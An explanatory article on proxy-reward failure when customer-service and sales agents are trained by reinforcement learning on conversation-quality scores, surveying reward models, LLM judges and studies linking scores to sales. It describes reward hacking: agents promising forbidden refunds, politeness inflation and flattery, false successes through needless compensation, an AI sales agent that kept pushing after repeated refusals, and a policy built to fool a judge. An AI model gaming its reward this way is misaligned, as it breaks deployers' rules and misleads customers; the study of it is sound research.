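# Proxy-reward failure in dialogue reinforcement learning: when training for fluent conversation neglects company rules and business outcomes

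## What is a proxy reward in dialogue training, and what is the failure?

Companies use language models to answer complaints, handle refunds, collect payments and sell things. One way to train these agents is reinforcement learning, in which the model holds many conversations, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The company's overall goal, called the true objective, is usually hard to express as a number during training, so developers score something easier to measure, often how good the replies sound. This substitute is called a proxy reward. Proxy-reward failure occurs when the agent keeps improving on the proxy but breaks the company's rules more often, or resolves no more cases and closes no more sales than before.

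### A conversation as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning needs a state (the situation the agent is in), an action and a reward. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, defines these for customer service. The state $s_t$ at turn $t$ is the whole conversation so far: the agent's written instructions, every customer message and every earlier action of the agent. The next action $a_t$ is the agent's reply, along with any reasoning behind it and any accompanying decision, such as paying compensation. The customer's answer produces the next state. In training, a user simulator (a second language model playing the customer) often supplies that answer. The agent's goal is to maximise the expected sum of rewards over the conversation.

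In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. In customer service, the word can also mean a company's own rules, such as its refund policy. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025), for instance, has a "policy compliance" score that measures obedience to the business's requirements. Here, "policy" and "dialogue policy" always mean the model being trained, and "company rules" means what the business requires or forbids the agent to say or do.

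A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a set of company rules that fixes the steps of a conversation and their order. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) represents an SOP for financial sales as a directed graph, with a node for each stage (opening remarks, product introduction and so on) and an edge for each permitted move between stages. At every turn the agent may stay at its current stage or follow an edge to another, and any other move breaks the SOP even if the reply is well worded.

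The reward can come after each reply (a turn-level reward) or once, when the conversation ends (a session-level reward). Gao and colleagues use both. The simulated customer gives a satisfaction score at the end, and a language model grades each reply against written principles covering dialogue logic, empathy and business compliance, with 0 for a violation, 0.5 for partial adherence and 1 for full compliance. A language model that scores replies against written criteria is called an LLM judge. The training framework in *RL-ADA* (2026) also uses both kinds of reward. It combines rule-based signals during the conversation, a judge's score between −2 and +2 at the end, and fixed deductions for procedural failures, such as 1.2 points for skipping identity verification.

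### How training changes the model

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate recorded conversations. The model becomes fluent in service talk but also copies bad habits from the recordings, such as the premature concessions to customers that Gao and colleagues mention. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, a model that had only imitated human replies showed critical business risk in 39.5% of cases, compared with 8.7% for the full training method. Because a model can sound right and still break rules before any reinforcement learning, it is harder to tell which failures the reward caused.

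Reinforcement learning needs a source of rewards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes a very influential method. People compare replies, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score any reply, and the policy is trained to increase that score. Each episode ends after one reply, and the reward model scores only that reply to its prompt, so the score doesn't reflect what happens in the rest of the conversation.

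The algorithm in that recipe is PPO, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO works with the advantage of an action, written $\hat A_t$, which is how much better the action did than expected. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. To form the expectation, PPO trains a second network, the value function, that predicts future reward from the current state. It also limits the size of each step. If $\rho_t$ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, PPO maximises the average of

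$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a good action has become 20% more likely, making it even more likely in the same update brings no further gain. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without any limit.

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value function, since that second network is typically about as large as the policy and expensive to train. The policy instead makes several attempts at the same task, and the advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward relative to the group:

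$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

*DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. An attempt therefore counts as good when it scores higher than the others, even if all of them are poor.

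Both algorithms usually come with a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model. In the PPO version the reward becomes

$$r - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model (normally the one that SFT produced) and $\beta$ sets the price. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) added such a charge to stop the policy from drifting too far from its origin. Its usual purpose is to limit over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a rising proxy reward still improves the true objective.

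The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but the reward still determines the direction. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), chatbots trained with a KL penalty kept to realistic language but became more polite, cheerful and supportive, presumably because such talk had drawn positive responses in the recorded data. People rated these bots higher than the alternatives. This was arguably a success for open-ended chat, but a customer who needs a payment corrected wants something else from the conversation.

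### What the deployer wants, and what counts as failure

A business that deploys a service or sales agent wants it to do at least three things: hold clear, coherent, and courteous conversations, follow company rules, and achieve the intended business outcome. A business outcome is a result outside the text, such as a completed payment or a resolved case.

A fluent reply can easily break company rules or harm the business outcome. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (2025), on an agent that negotiates room prices with hotels, gives examples of replies labeled as wrong in its training data. In one, the agent ends the conversation too early although the hotel has already agreed. In another, it uses "work-order", a term the company reserves for internal use. Outcomes can also be misleading measures of success. Gao and colleagues describe "false successes", where the agent resolves the case only by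 handing out unnecessary compensation or dragging the conversation out.

A conversation-quality score, meaning any score of how good the replies sound or read, is practical because a reward model or an LLM judge can produce one for every reply within seconds. By contrast, a sale may come only at the end of a long conversation or never, and checking that replies follow the company's rules requires writing all the rules down in a form that a program or a judge can apply.

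An invented example shows the problem. A customer asks for a refund that the company's rules do not allow. Reply A is warm and apologetic, and promises the refund. Reply B is plainer. It explains correctly that a refund is not available and offers something useful that is. Suppose each reply has a score from 0 to 1 on each of the three things the company wants:

| | Fluency | Compliance with company rules | Business outcome |
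|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Reply B | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 |

Anyone running the company would choose B. A reward computed from the fluency column alone puts A first.

One such ranking is only an error in the reward, while the failure occurs during training. Let $Q$, $C$ and $O$ be the average quality, compliance and outcome of the policy's conversations, and let the reward measure $Q$. The failure has occurred if $Q$ rises over a stretch of training while $C$ or $O$ stalls or falls. A stall counts only if there was room to improve, and $C$ has no room to improve if the agent already breaks no rules.

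This is wider than the usual definitions of reward hacking, the general name for raising a proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the true objective or harms it. In *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a score is a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward across the behaviour of some base policy. Hacking occurs if training on the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. If the base policy is the SFT model, an agent that becomes much more fluent but resolves exactly as many cases as before has not hacked its reward by this standard, even though the company paid for training and gained no resolutions. If sales rise and compliance falls, whether the true reward has dropped depends on how many extra sales would offset a breach, which few companies have specified.

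Theory shows that this failure is possible, but not that it will occur in a given system. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, across all stochastic policies, this holds for a pair of reward functions only if one of them is constant. A constant reward gives the model nothing to learn from, so every useful fluency score is hackable in principle. But real training reaches only a few of the possible policies. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that many reward errors do no damage. A wrong score on a reply that the model hardly ever writes barely affects training, and an undeservedly low score on a mediocre reply can even speed up progress by steering the model away from it. Their proofs cover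 a simplified setting with a single prompt. Still, the two results together imply that it is not enough to show that a fluency score is imperfect, which is easy. Any harm to compliance or outcomes has to be measured separately.

The failure is also hard to notice. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe that reward hacking in language models rarely looks like a total collapse, because the model learns to look good under evaluation. They list "politeness inflation" among the surface-level forms, along with verbosity and flattery. A refund agent with this problem would probably make a good impression on someone who only skimmed its transcripts.

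### Telling the failure apart from lack of ability

An agent may also break a rule because it lacks the ability to follow the rule. The procedure may be too long for the model to track, or the model may not understand the refund terms. Better rewards would do little to fix either problem.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), a paper on the programming model Codex, calls a model misaligned if it gives one output when the user would prefer another, despite being able to produce the preferred output and to tell when each is wanted. An ability counts even if it takes a different prompt or a little fine-tuning to bring it out. Codex was misaligned by this definition because it wrote buggier code after prompts containing subtly buggy code than after clean examples, and the gap grew with the size of the model.

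We can test the refund agent the same way, by asking it whether the rules allow the refund, then showing it the rule and asking for a reply. If it answers correctly and writes something like reply B, it was able to apply the rule, and something other than inability must explain reply A. Comparing the agent with its SFT version then separates what reinforcement learning changed from what the agent had already learned by imitation.

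A model's ability has some effect on how severe the failure is. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on held-out tests of the same specification. Both strong and weak models scored close to full marks on the visible tests. The stronger models did better on the held-out tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, but even the strongest model had a gap. If service agents behave similarly, a better base model will reduce the problem without removing it. This extrapolates from programming, where the specification is far more explicit than in most customer conversations.

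### From choosing moves to writing replies

The early systems had little opportunity to fail in this way. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes the training of NJFun, a telephone service built around 2000 for finding things to do in New Jersey. The system could choose between two moves in each of 42 situations. In some, it could ask an open question or a more restrictive one; in others, it could confirm what it had heard or carry on. That makes $2^{42}$ possible policies, but people had written all the prompts in advance, and the designers had allowed only moves that made sense. The system received a single reward at the end of each dialogue: +1 if it had queried its database for exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's assigned task, and −1 otherwise.

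Singh and colleagues trained NJFun's policy on 311 calls in which the system chose its actions at random, then tested it on 124 new calls. Task completion rose from 52% to 64% (p = 0.059, just short of the conventional threshold). A more lenient measure, which gave partial credit, improved significantly. Callers' ratings, such as ease of use and whether they would use the system again, did not change significantly. NJFun is close to the reverse of the present problem, because training on task completion improved completion and left callers' ratings about the same.

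When a policy writes the text itself, it can produce nonsense, so something has to score the text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) trained a chatbot whose possible actions were all possible utterances, an infinite set. It noted that task-oriented systems often depended on hand-built templates and rewards that people had to design anew for each domain. The chatbot's reward was a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.25 on how easy an utterance was to answer, 0.25 on whether it added new information and 0.5 on coherence. The reward included no outcome because the bot learned from film subtitles and had no task to complete. The InstructGPT recipe later replaced such hand-made formulas with learned human preferences, but these were also judgements of text. Service agents came to be trained this way too, although their work has rules to follow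 and results to achieve.

In *Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe an "efficiency trap" in e-commerce and customer service, in which systems have strong technical scores but bring little gain in conversion rate (the share of conversations that end in a sale), user satisfaction or first-contact resolution. They argue that rewards in long conversations are sparse and delayed because the sale becomes visible only at the end. PPO then struggles with credit assignment (working out which turns caused the result) and settles into poor solutions such as "over-emphasizing fluency while neglecting SOP compliance".

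The paper makes this claim in its review of earlier work, to motivate its own training method, GOPO, but none of its experiments tests fluency against SOP compliance. Its four evaluation measures cover task completion, the business usefulness of replies, overlap with reference replies and general dialogue quality, but not the rate of SOP violations. On task completion, PPO scored higher than SFT on all four datasets, for example 0.858 against 0.836 on the first. These scores don't refute the claim, since an agent can complete more tasks and still skip disclaimers, but they don't support the idea that PPO training sacrifices results.

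Xu and colleagues give two causes for the failure: common training methods reward technical criteria instead of business results, and the reward for business results comes too late and too rarely to teach the agent much. Training on sales should help if the first cause is to blame, but if the cause is delay, an agent trained only on sales could still neglect the SOP. It is hard to tell from a single number at the end of a long conversation which turn went wrong.

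## How well do conversation-quality scores predict business outcomes?

Business outcomes are rare as well as late. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese matchmaking platform where only 319 of 59,316 sales conversations, about 0.5%, led to a verified payment. If an agent were trained with GRPO on groups of 64 attempts, each with that chance of a sale, about 70% of the groups would contain no sale. A group in which every attempt earns the same reward provides no training signal. Outcomes also depend on factors other than the conversation, such as the price, the customer's budget and whether the customer had already decided to buy.

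Conversation-quality scores are quicker to obtain than business results. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, observe that teams default to cheap LLM judges because user satisfaction and business results are expensive to measure. Whether this substitution is reasonable depends on how closely the scores track those results, but researchers have mostly checked the scores against people's opinions of the text.

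### What researchers checked the scores against

BLEU, one of the older automatic scores, compares a reply with a reference reply written by a person. It counts how many of the reply's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalises replies that are too short. BLEU came from machine translation, where good translations of a sentence tend to share words, but good replies in a conversation often don't. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give the example of someone who suggests seeing a film. The reference reply declines and the model's reply accepts. Both are reasonable, but they share no words, so the model's reply gets a BLEU score of 0.

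Liu and colleagues compared BLEU with human ratings of individual replies. On Twitter conversations, the versions of BLEU that count word sequences had correlations of about 0.35 with the ratings. On technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, which are closer to customer service, no version had a correlation distinguishable from zero. Ratings from two halves of the human raters had a correlation of about 0.95, so disagreement among raters doesn't explain the low correlations with BLEU. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) reported even lower correlations for word overlap, and much higher ones for a metric that learned to predict human scores.

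Reward models also learn from people. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual formula. The model learns a score $r$ such that, for a prompt $x$, the probability of preferring reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

Developers then test the model on comparisons it has not seen. In RewardBench 2, a reward model usually has to pick the one correct reply out of four, in areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. None of these areas involves closing a sale or resolving a customer's case.

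LLM judges are normally assessed by how often they agree with human annotators. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank built judges for an agent that deals with undelivered cards. Three operations analysts labelled each conversation as passing or failing a specific check, and the majority label was used. On whether the agent had failed in reissuing a card, a judge with a short handwritten prompt matched the analysts 78% of the time, and an automatically optimised prompt raised this to 82%. On the use of delivery data, the handwritten prompt matched them only 58% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common label. An optimised prompt raised this to 73%.

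Agreement with annotators also varies with the judge and the question. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that no single judge model was best on every metric, and recommends calibrating each metric separately in each domain. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) warns that scores from a new judge model are not comparable with human scores or an older judge's scores. It suggests running each new judge on a fixed set of conversations and rescaling its scores to match the mean and spread of the human scores. Rescaling does not change the order of the scores, so it cannot correct a judge that ranks conversations wrongly.

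Satisfaction ratings come from the customers themselves, but few customers give them. In *What sentiment analysis can't see*, Potteiger (2026) analysed 70,450 support conversations from a fundraising platform, where customers had rated only 5.55% of the conversations. The tone of the customer's messages correlated with the rating at 0.36, while a language model's estimate of the customer's satisfaction correlated at 0.47. Some customers stayed civil throughout and still gave the lowest rating, including one who called a refund process "too convoluted". The agent's tone could be an even weaker guide to satisfaction than the customer's.

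The few customers who answer surveys may also be unrepresentative. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) analyzed about 9,000 conversations at a consumer-goods firm. Average satisfaction was 3.62 in the surveyed sessions and 2.91 across all sessions. They also had a model score satisfaction with the agent, the outcome and the effort required. These scores were so closely correlated that adding them to the overall score did not improve predictions of the customer's rating. Both studies come from Dimension Labs, whose platform does this kind of annotation.

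Even a perfect measure of satisfaction would not measure business outcomes. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can raise customers' satisfaction with its AI agent by handing difficult cases and frustrated customers to human staff. The agent then resolves a smaller share of cases on its own.

### PARADISE: learning what matters from ratings

In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to learn from data which features of a dialogue matter, instead of leaving the choice to designers. Their method first measures task success by checking which pieces of information the user and the system managed to exchange, such as the departure city and time of a train. The measure is

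$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)},$$

where $P(A)$ is how often the information was right and $P(E)$ is how often it would be right by chance. The method then counts costs, such as the number of utterances or of repairs after a misunderstanding. Finally, it puts these measures on a common scale and uses linear regression to find the weights that best predict users' satisfaction ratings.

Walker and colleagues illustrated this with invented data on 16 users of two train-timetable systems. The regression gave

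$$\text{performance} = 0.40\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - 0.78\,\mathcal{N}(\text{repairs}),$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ expresses each measure in standard deviations from its mean. The formula accounted for 92% of the variation in satisfaction, but that only demonstrates the arithmetic, since the data were made up. The example is still instructive. System A was better at the task (an average $\kappa$ of 0.83 against 0.66), but needed many more repairs, and the formula put system B ahead. A developer who used the formula as a reward would have favoured the system that failed more often, because the regression had learned what pleased users.

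Once the weights are known, the developer can stop collecting ratings and predict satisfaction from the other measures. Walker and colleagues urged caution about applying one system's weights to other systems or tasks. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes later tests that fitted the regression on one system's dialogues and applied it to another's. The regression's accuracy varied considerably between systems, and it could not distinguish between groups of users.

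### Testing quality scores against payments

Chen and colleagues asked a similar question with payment in place of satisfaction. They studied a platform whose customers are parents looking for a partner for an adult child. The service costs between ¥469 for a month and ¥1,688 for a year. The main study used 60 conversations held by human consultants, 25 of which led to payment. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each transcript from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions. The table gives each dimension's weight in the overall score (the composite) and its Spearman correlation with payment, a measure of how closely two rankings agree, from −1 to 1.

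| Dimension | Weight in composite | Correlation with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Need elicitation (finding out what the customer wants) | 20% | 0.368 |
| Pacing (judging when to advance and when to pause) | 20% | 0.354 |
| Emotional empathy | 20% | 0.178 |
| Product accuracy | 10% | 0.156 |
| Objection handling | 15% | 0.143 |
| Brand consistency | 5% | 0.138 |
| Contextual memory | 10% | 0.018 |
| **Composite** | | **0.272** |

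The composite score predicted payment, though weakly. Conversations that led to payment averaged 2.82 and the others 2.46. Of the seven dimensions tested, only need elicitation and pacing remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Conversations that led to payment scored about three quarters of a standard deviation higher on each. The result for pacing became slightly stronger when Chen and colleagues controlled for conversation length, so length did not explain it.

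The rubric has no dimension for fluency, so the study can't show whether fluent conversations sell. Empathy is probably the closest dimension, but its correlation of 0.178 could easily be due to chance in a sample of 60.

### Why an average can predict worse than its parts

Chen and colleagues use the term "composite dilution" for a composite that predicts the outcome less well than its best dimensions. The arithmetic is easiest with two dimensions. Let their correlations with the outcome be $r_1$ and $r_2$, and their correlation with each other $c$. If both are on the same scale, their average has a correlation with the outcome of

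$$\frac{r_1 + r_2}{\sqrt{2(1 + c)}}.$$

Take one dimension with a correlation of 0.36, another with 0.02, and no relationship between the two. The average has a correlation of 0.27, so a quarter of the useful dimension's predictive power is gone. The second dimension makes the average vary for reasons unconnected with the sale. Averaging two unrelated dimensions that each have a correlation of 0.36 would instead raise it to 0.51. Combining scores therefore helps when each adds something about the outcome. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and only approximate for rank correlations.)

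This matters for training because a composite score rises when any of its dimensions improves. If contextual memory is easier to improve than pacing, a model can raise its reward by remembering more without pacing the sale any better. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a model to test it.

They also tried other weights. The composite in the table uses weights from 5% to 20%, although their paper often calls it "equal-weighted". With truly equal weights, the correlation was 0.230 and no longer significant. A version that gave pacing 40% and memory nothing reached 0.351, no better than the 0.354 for the pacing score alone, which requires asking the judge only one question.

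The weights in the improved version came from an earlier pilot, but the test is only partly independent because Chen and colleagues compared six sets of weights on the same 60 conversations and highlighted the best. They therefore added a cross-validation. They ordered the conversations by date, split them into four parts, chose weights on three parts and tested them on the fourth, repeating this for each part. The chosen weights had an average correlation of 0.294 on the unseen conversations, compared with 0.179 for equal weights.

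This is weaker evidence for reweighting than it appears, because each test had only 15 conversations and the results varied widely. The standard deviation across the four tests was about 0.4 for both methods, over three times the difference between them. The chosen weights won three of the four tests, but they would win at least three 31% of the time if each test were a coin toss. The study also did not test whether the composite's correlation of 0.272 is reliably lower than need elicitation's 0.368. With 60 conversations, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2.

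### The pilot that pointed the other way

The pilot had seemed to show a much more alarming result, that better conversations were less likely to end in a deal. Across its 14 conversations, those that ended in a deal had an average quality score of 2.48, compared with 2.70 for those that did not.

However, all three deals came from human consultants, and none of the ten conversations by the platform's AI agent ended in a deal. Comparing deals with failures therefore mostly meant comparing people with the AI agent, which scored higher on memory (3.70 against 2.60 for the consultants) and lower on pacing (1.60 against 2.40). Chen and colleagues had also picked the human conversations from completed transactions and the AI ones for high engagement, so the two groups were not comparable. In the larger study's analysis of human consultants only, conversations that led to payment scored higher,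 and the paradox disappeared.

The pilot's result also depended on how one conversation was classified. The pilot had no payment records, so it counted a conversation as a deal once the customer began seriously discussing the price. One human conversation came from the completed transactions but never reached that stage, so it counted as a failure. It scored 3.45, the highest of any human conversation. If it had counted as a deal, the deals would have scored higher than the failures, 2.73 to 2.62. The ten AI conversations without a sale also reveal little, because at the consultants' rate of 0.5%, ten conversations would produce no sale about 95% of the time.

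The AI agent's transcripts give a more direct reason for concern. In six of the ten, the customer rejected the sales pitch at least three times and the agent kept selling. In seven, it expressed empathy and immediately followed with a purchase link. But when Chen and colleagues took 50 moments from successful human conversations and compared the agent's next reply with the consultant's, each won 19 times, with 12 ties. The agent's replies scored higher on empathy and relevance but lower on naturalness. A reward based on single replies could have rated this agent about as highly as the consultants.

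### How much the correlations would mean in practice

Sales made up 42% of the main sample but only about 0.5% of the platform's conversations. Oversampling is a normal way to study rare events, but it inflates correlations. If two groups differ by $d$ standard deviations and a share $p$ of conversations end in a sale, the correlation is approximately

$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + 1/(p(1-p))}}.$$

The composite's $d$ was 0.56. The formula gives 0.27 when $p = 0.42$, which matches the reported figure, and 0.04 when $p$ is the platform's real rate.

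The score can be useful despite a correlation of 0.04. After controlling for length, each extra point on pacing multiplied the odds of payment by about 3.2, and oversampling does not distort odds ratios. That would raise a conversation's chance of a sale from 0.5% to roughly 1.7%. An effect of that size, if real, would be valuable to a sales manager, even though more than 98% of the better-paced conversations would still end without a sale.

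It is much less certain that pacing caused the gap. The judge read whole transcripts, including the customer's side. Parents who arrive ready to pay answer questions and rarely object, which makes the consultant look well paced. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest scoring only the early part of each conversation, but had not yet done so. The gap may also have been widened by how the conversations were selected, since those with paying customers came from a set of 170 that the company had marked as "golden". No human had checked the judge's scores on these dimensions.

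### Where better scores went with better results

Nubank's results are more encouraging. Gupta and colleagues compared how often successive versions of the card-delivery agent failed the judges' checks with how they then performed with real customers. Versions that failed less often had higher customer ratings and resolved more cases without human help. One version improved only slightly, both on the checks and with customers. Compared with the first version, the two best versions had average failure rates 20 to 25 percentage points lower and customer ratings 37 points higher.

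The judges checked whether the agent verified the customer's details, consulted the delivery data, reissued cards properly and resolved the case completely. These checks are close to the business outcome and quite different from a general impression of quality. The score for conciseness, the only stylistic check, got worse when Nubank moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, but the results with customers improved.

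Still, Gupta and colleagues plot the relationship without giving a correlation coefficient, and there were only about ten versions. The versions also differed in what they could do. The first could only look up information and transfer customers to a person, while later ones could track deliveries and reissue cards. These additions would improve both the scores and the outcomes, even if the scores were useless as a target. Nubank used the judges to choose between versions that people had designed, and did not train a model to maximise the judges' scores.

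### Why a correlation does not settle what training will do

Most of these correlations come from comparing different conversations with different customers, but reinforcement learning often needs to compare several replies to the same customer. A score can be good at one of these comparisons and poor at the other.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared an LLM judge's scores with reference scores on 5,000 prompts, with four candidate replies to each. The correlation was 0.47 across all replies, but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Picking the reply the judge scored highest for each prompt achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought.

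The reason is that some prompts get better replies than others from every model. If $S_{x,i}$ is the score of reply $i$ to prompt $x$, it has two parts:

$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + \varepsilon_{x,i}.$$

The judge's score for a reply is the average for the prompt plus $\varepsilon_{x,i}$, the part that sets the reply apart from the others. The prompt average accounted for about three quarters of the variation in scores. GRPO subtracts the group's average before it computes an advantage, so only $\varepsilon_{x,i}$ guides the training. Ties weaken this signal further, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both replies the same one in about two thirds of comparisons. Asking the judge to pick the better of two replies recovered much of the lost information, at least in a simpler test with two candidates.

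The matchmaking correlations have the same weakness. A willing customer can raise both the pacing score and the chance of payment. Using the same simulated customer for every attempt would remove that shared cause, but nobody has measured how much of the 0.354 correlation would remain.

Even a score that correctly ranks replies to the same customer can fail once a model is trained on it, because training changes the replies. A model trained on a judge's pacing score would get better at whatever raises that score, whereas the human consultants were not choosing their words to raise it. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a traffic simulator, where higher average speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving. When they trained a policy to maximise speed as a proxy, the relationship broke down and commutes became worse than under the original driving. The same happened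 in their simulations of pandemic control and blood-glucose regulation, and in a language model trained on human preferences.

Tests of reward models show a milder version of the problem. Malik and colleagues found that, across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with how well the models picked the best of 16 existing replies. The scores predicted the results of PPO training poorly. Among 17 reward models, all the reasonably good ones produced similar results, except for some top scorers that did badly because they were built from a different, though closely related, starting model than the policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks' rankings of reward models with the rankings after PPO training and found correlations between 0.03 and 0.37.

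Landesberg and Narayan propose rechecking the score against a small sample of true results for each new policy. In their experiment on 4,961 prompts, the check detected a policy designed to mislead the judge, and true labels for 5% of the data were enough to rank the policies almost perfectly. They could get a true label for any reply they chose, but on the matchmaking platform, a 5% sample of 5,000 conversations would contain only about one sale.

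## How does training on one quality score lead away from the goal?

A quality score can fail as a training target in two ways. It can leave out something the company wants, such as obedience to its refund rules, which training then sacrifices for a higher score or leaves to chance. It can also give high marks to replies that people would not find good, and training then makes those replies more common. The two problems need different fixes, because a more accurate fluency score won't teach an agent the refund rules, and adding those rules to the reward won't stop a fluency score from overrating long, flattering replies.

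*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) divides flawed rewards into three types: those that give the right things the wrong weights, those that measure a stand-in for the goal, and those that measure the right thing over too narrow a range. Rewarding fluency alone is an extreme case of wrong weights, because compliance and business outcomes get zero weight. A reward model trained on people's preferences measures a stand-in for quality. Scoring single replies covers too narrow a range if the company cares about whole conversations.

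### Omission: an accurate score for one part of the goal

Suppose that the fluency score is perfectly accurate, and take the refund agent's two replies again: A, which warmly promises the forbidden refund, and B, which plainly refuses it. If the company gives fluency a weight of 0.2, and compliance and outcome 0.4 each, the replies are worth

$$A: 0.2(0.9) + 0.4(0) + 0.4(0.2) = 0.26,$$
$$B: 0.2(0.7) + 0.4(1) + 0.4(0.6) = 0.78.$$

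Before training, the agent writes each of the two replies half the time, so its average value is 0.52. The developer then rewards fluency alone, with a KL penalty whose coefficient is $\beta$.

The policy that maximises the expected reward minus this penalty has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this formula by differentiating the objective with respect to each probability while holding their sum at 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that the same expression appears in physics as the Boltzmann distribution.

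Suppose reply A scores 0.2 higher than reply B on fluency, and the starting model is equally likely to give either. Training raises the odds of A over B from 1 to $e^{0.2/\beta}$. A smaller $\beta$ penalizes departures from the starting model less, so training favors the more fluent reply more strongly.

| | Share of reply A | Fluency | Compliance | Outcome | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
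| Before training | 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 55% | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 88% | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the agent has become more fluent but promises a forbidden refund 88% of the time, even though the fluency score was always accurate. If the developer had rewarded the company's full weighted value at the same $\beta$, reply A's share would have dropped below 1%.

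The result also depends on how often the SFT model already writes reply A. If it writes reply A 1% of the time and reply B otherwise, training at $\beta = 0.1$ raises reply A's share to about 7%. Compliance of about 93% might still look acceptable on a dashboard, although breaches have become about seven times as common.

With more than two replies, the effect on compliance depends on how compliance and fluency go together. Let $\eta = 1/\beta$ be the strength of training and $C$ the compliance of a reply. Differentiating the formula for the optimal policy gives

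$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[C]}{d\eta} = \mathrm{Cov}(C, r),$$

where the covariance is taken over the replies that the policy currently gives to one prompt. If the more fluent replies break the rules more often, compliance falls. If fluency and compliance are unrelated, compliance stays where it was, however much fluency improves. And if the fluent replies tend to be the compliant ones, compliance rises although nobody rewarded it.

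So leaving a quality out of the reward does no harm when the likely replies don't differ in that quality. If reply A were just as warm but correctly refused the refund, with compliance of 1 and an outcome score of 0.6, it would be worth 0.82, slightly more than reply B. Rewarding fluency alone at $\beta = 0.1$ would then raise the average value from 0.80 to about 0.815, and the agent would never break a rule. A company whose SFT model already complies in every likely reply can leave compliance out of the reward without harm, as long as that remains true for every kind of request the agent meets.

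In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world that compete for a limited resource, and an agent whose reward covers only some of those attributes. They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could reduce a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resource to increase a rewarded one and score higher, so the state would not be final.

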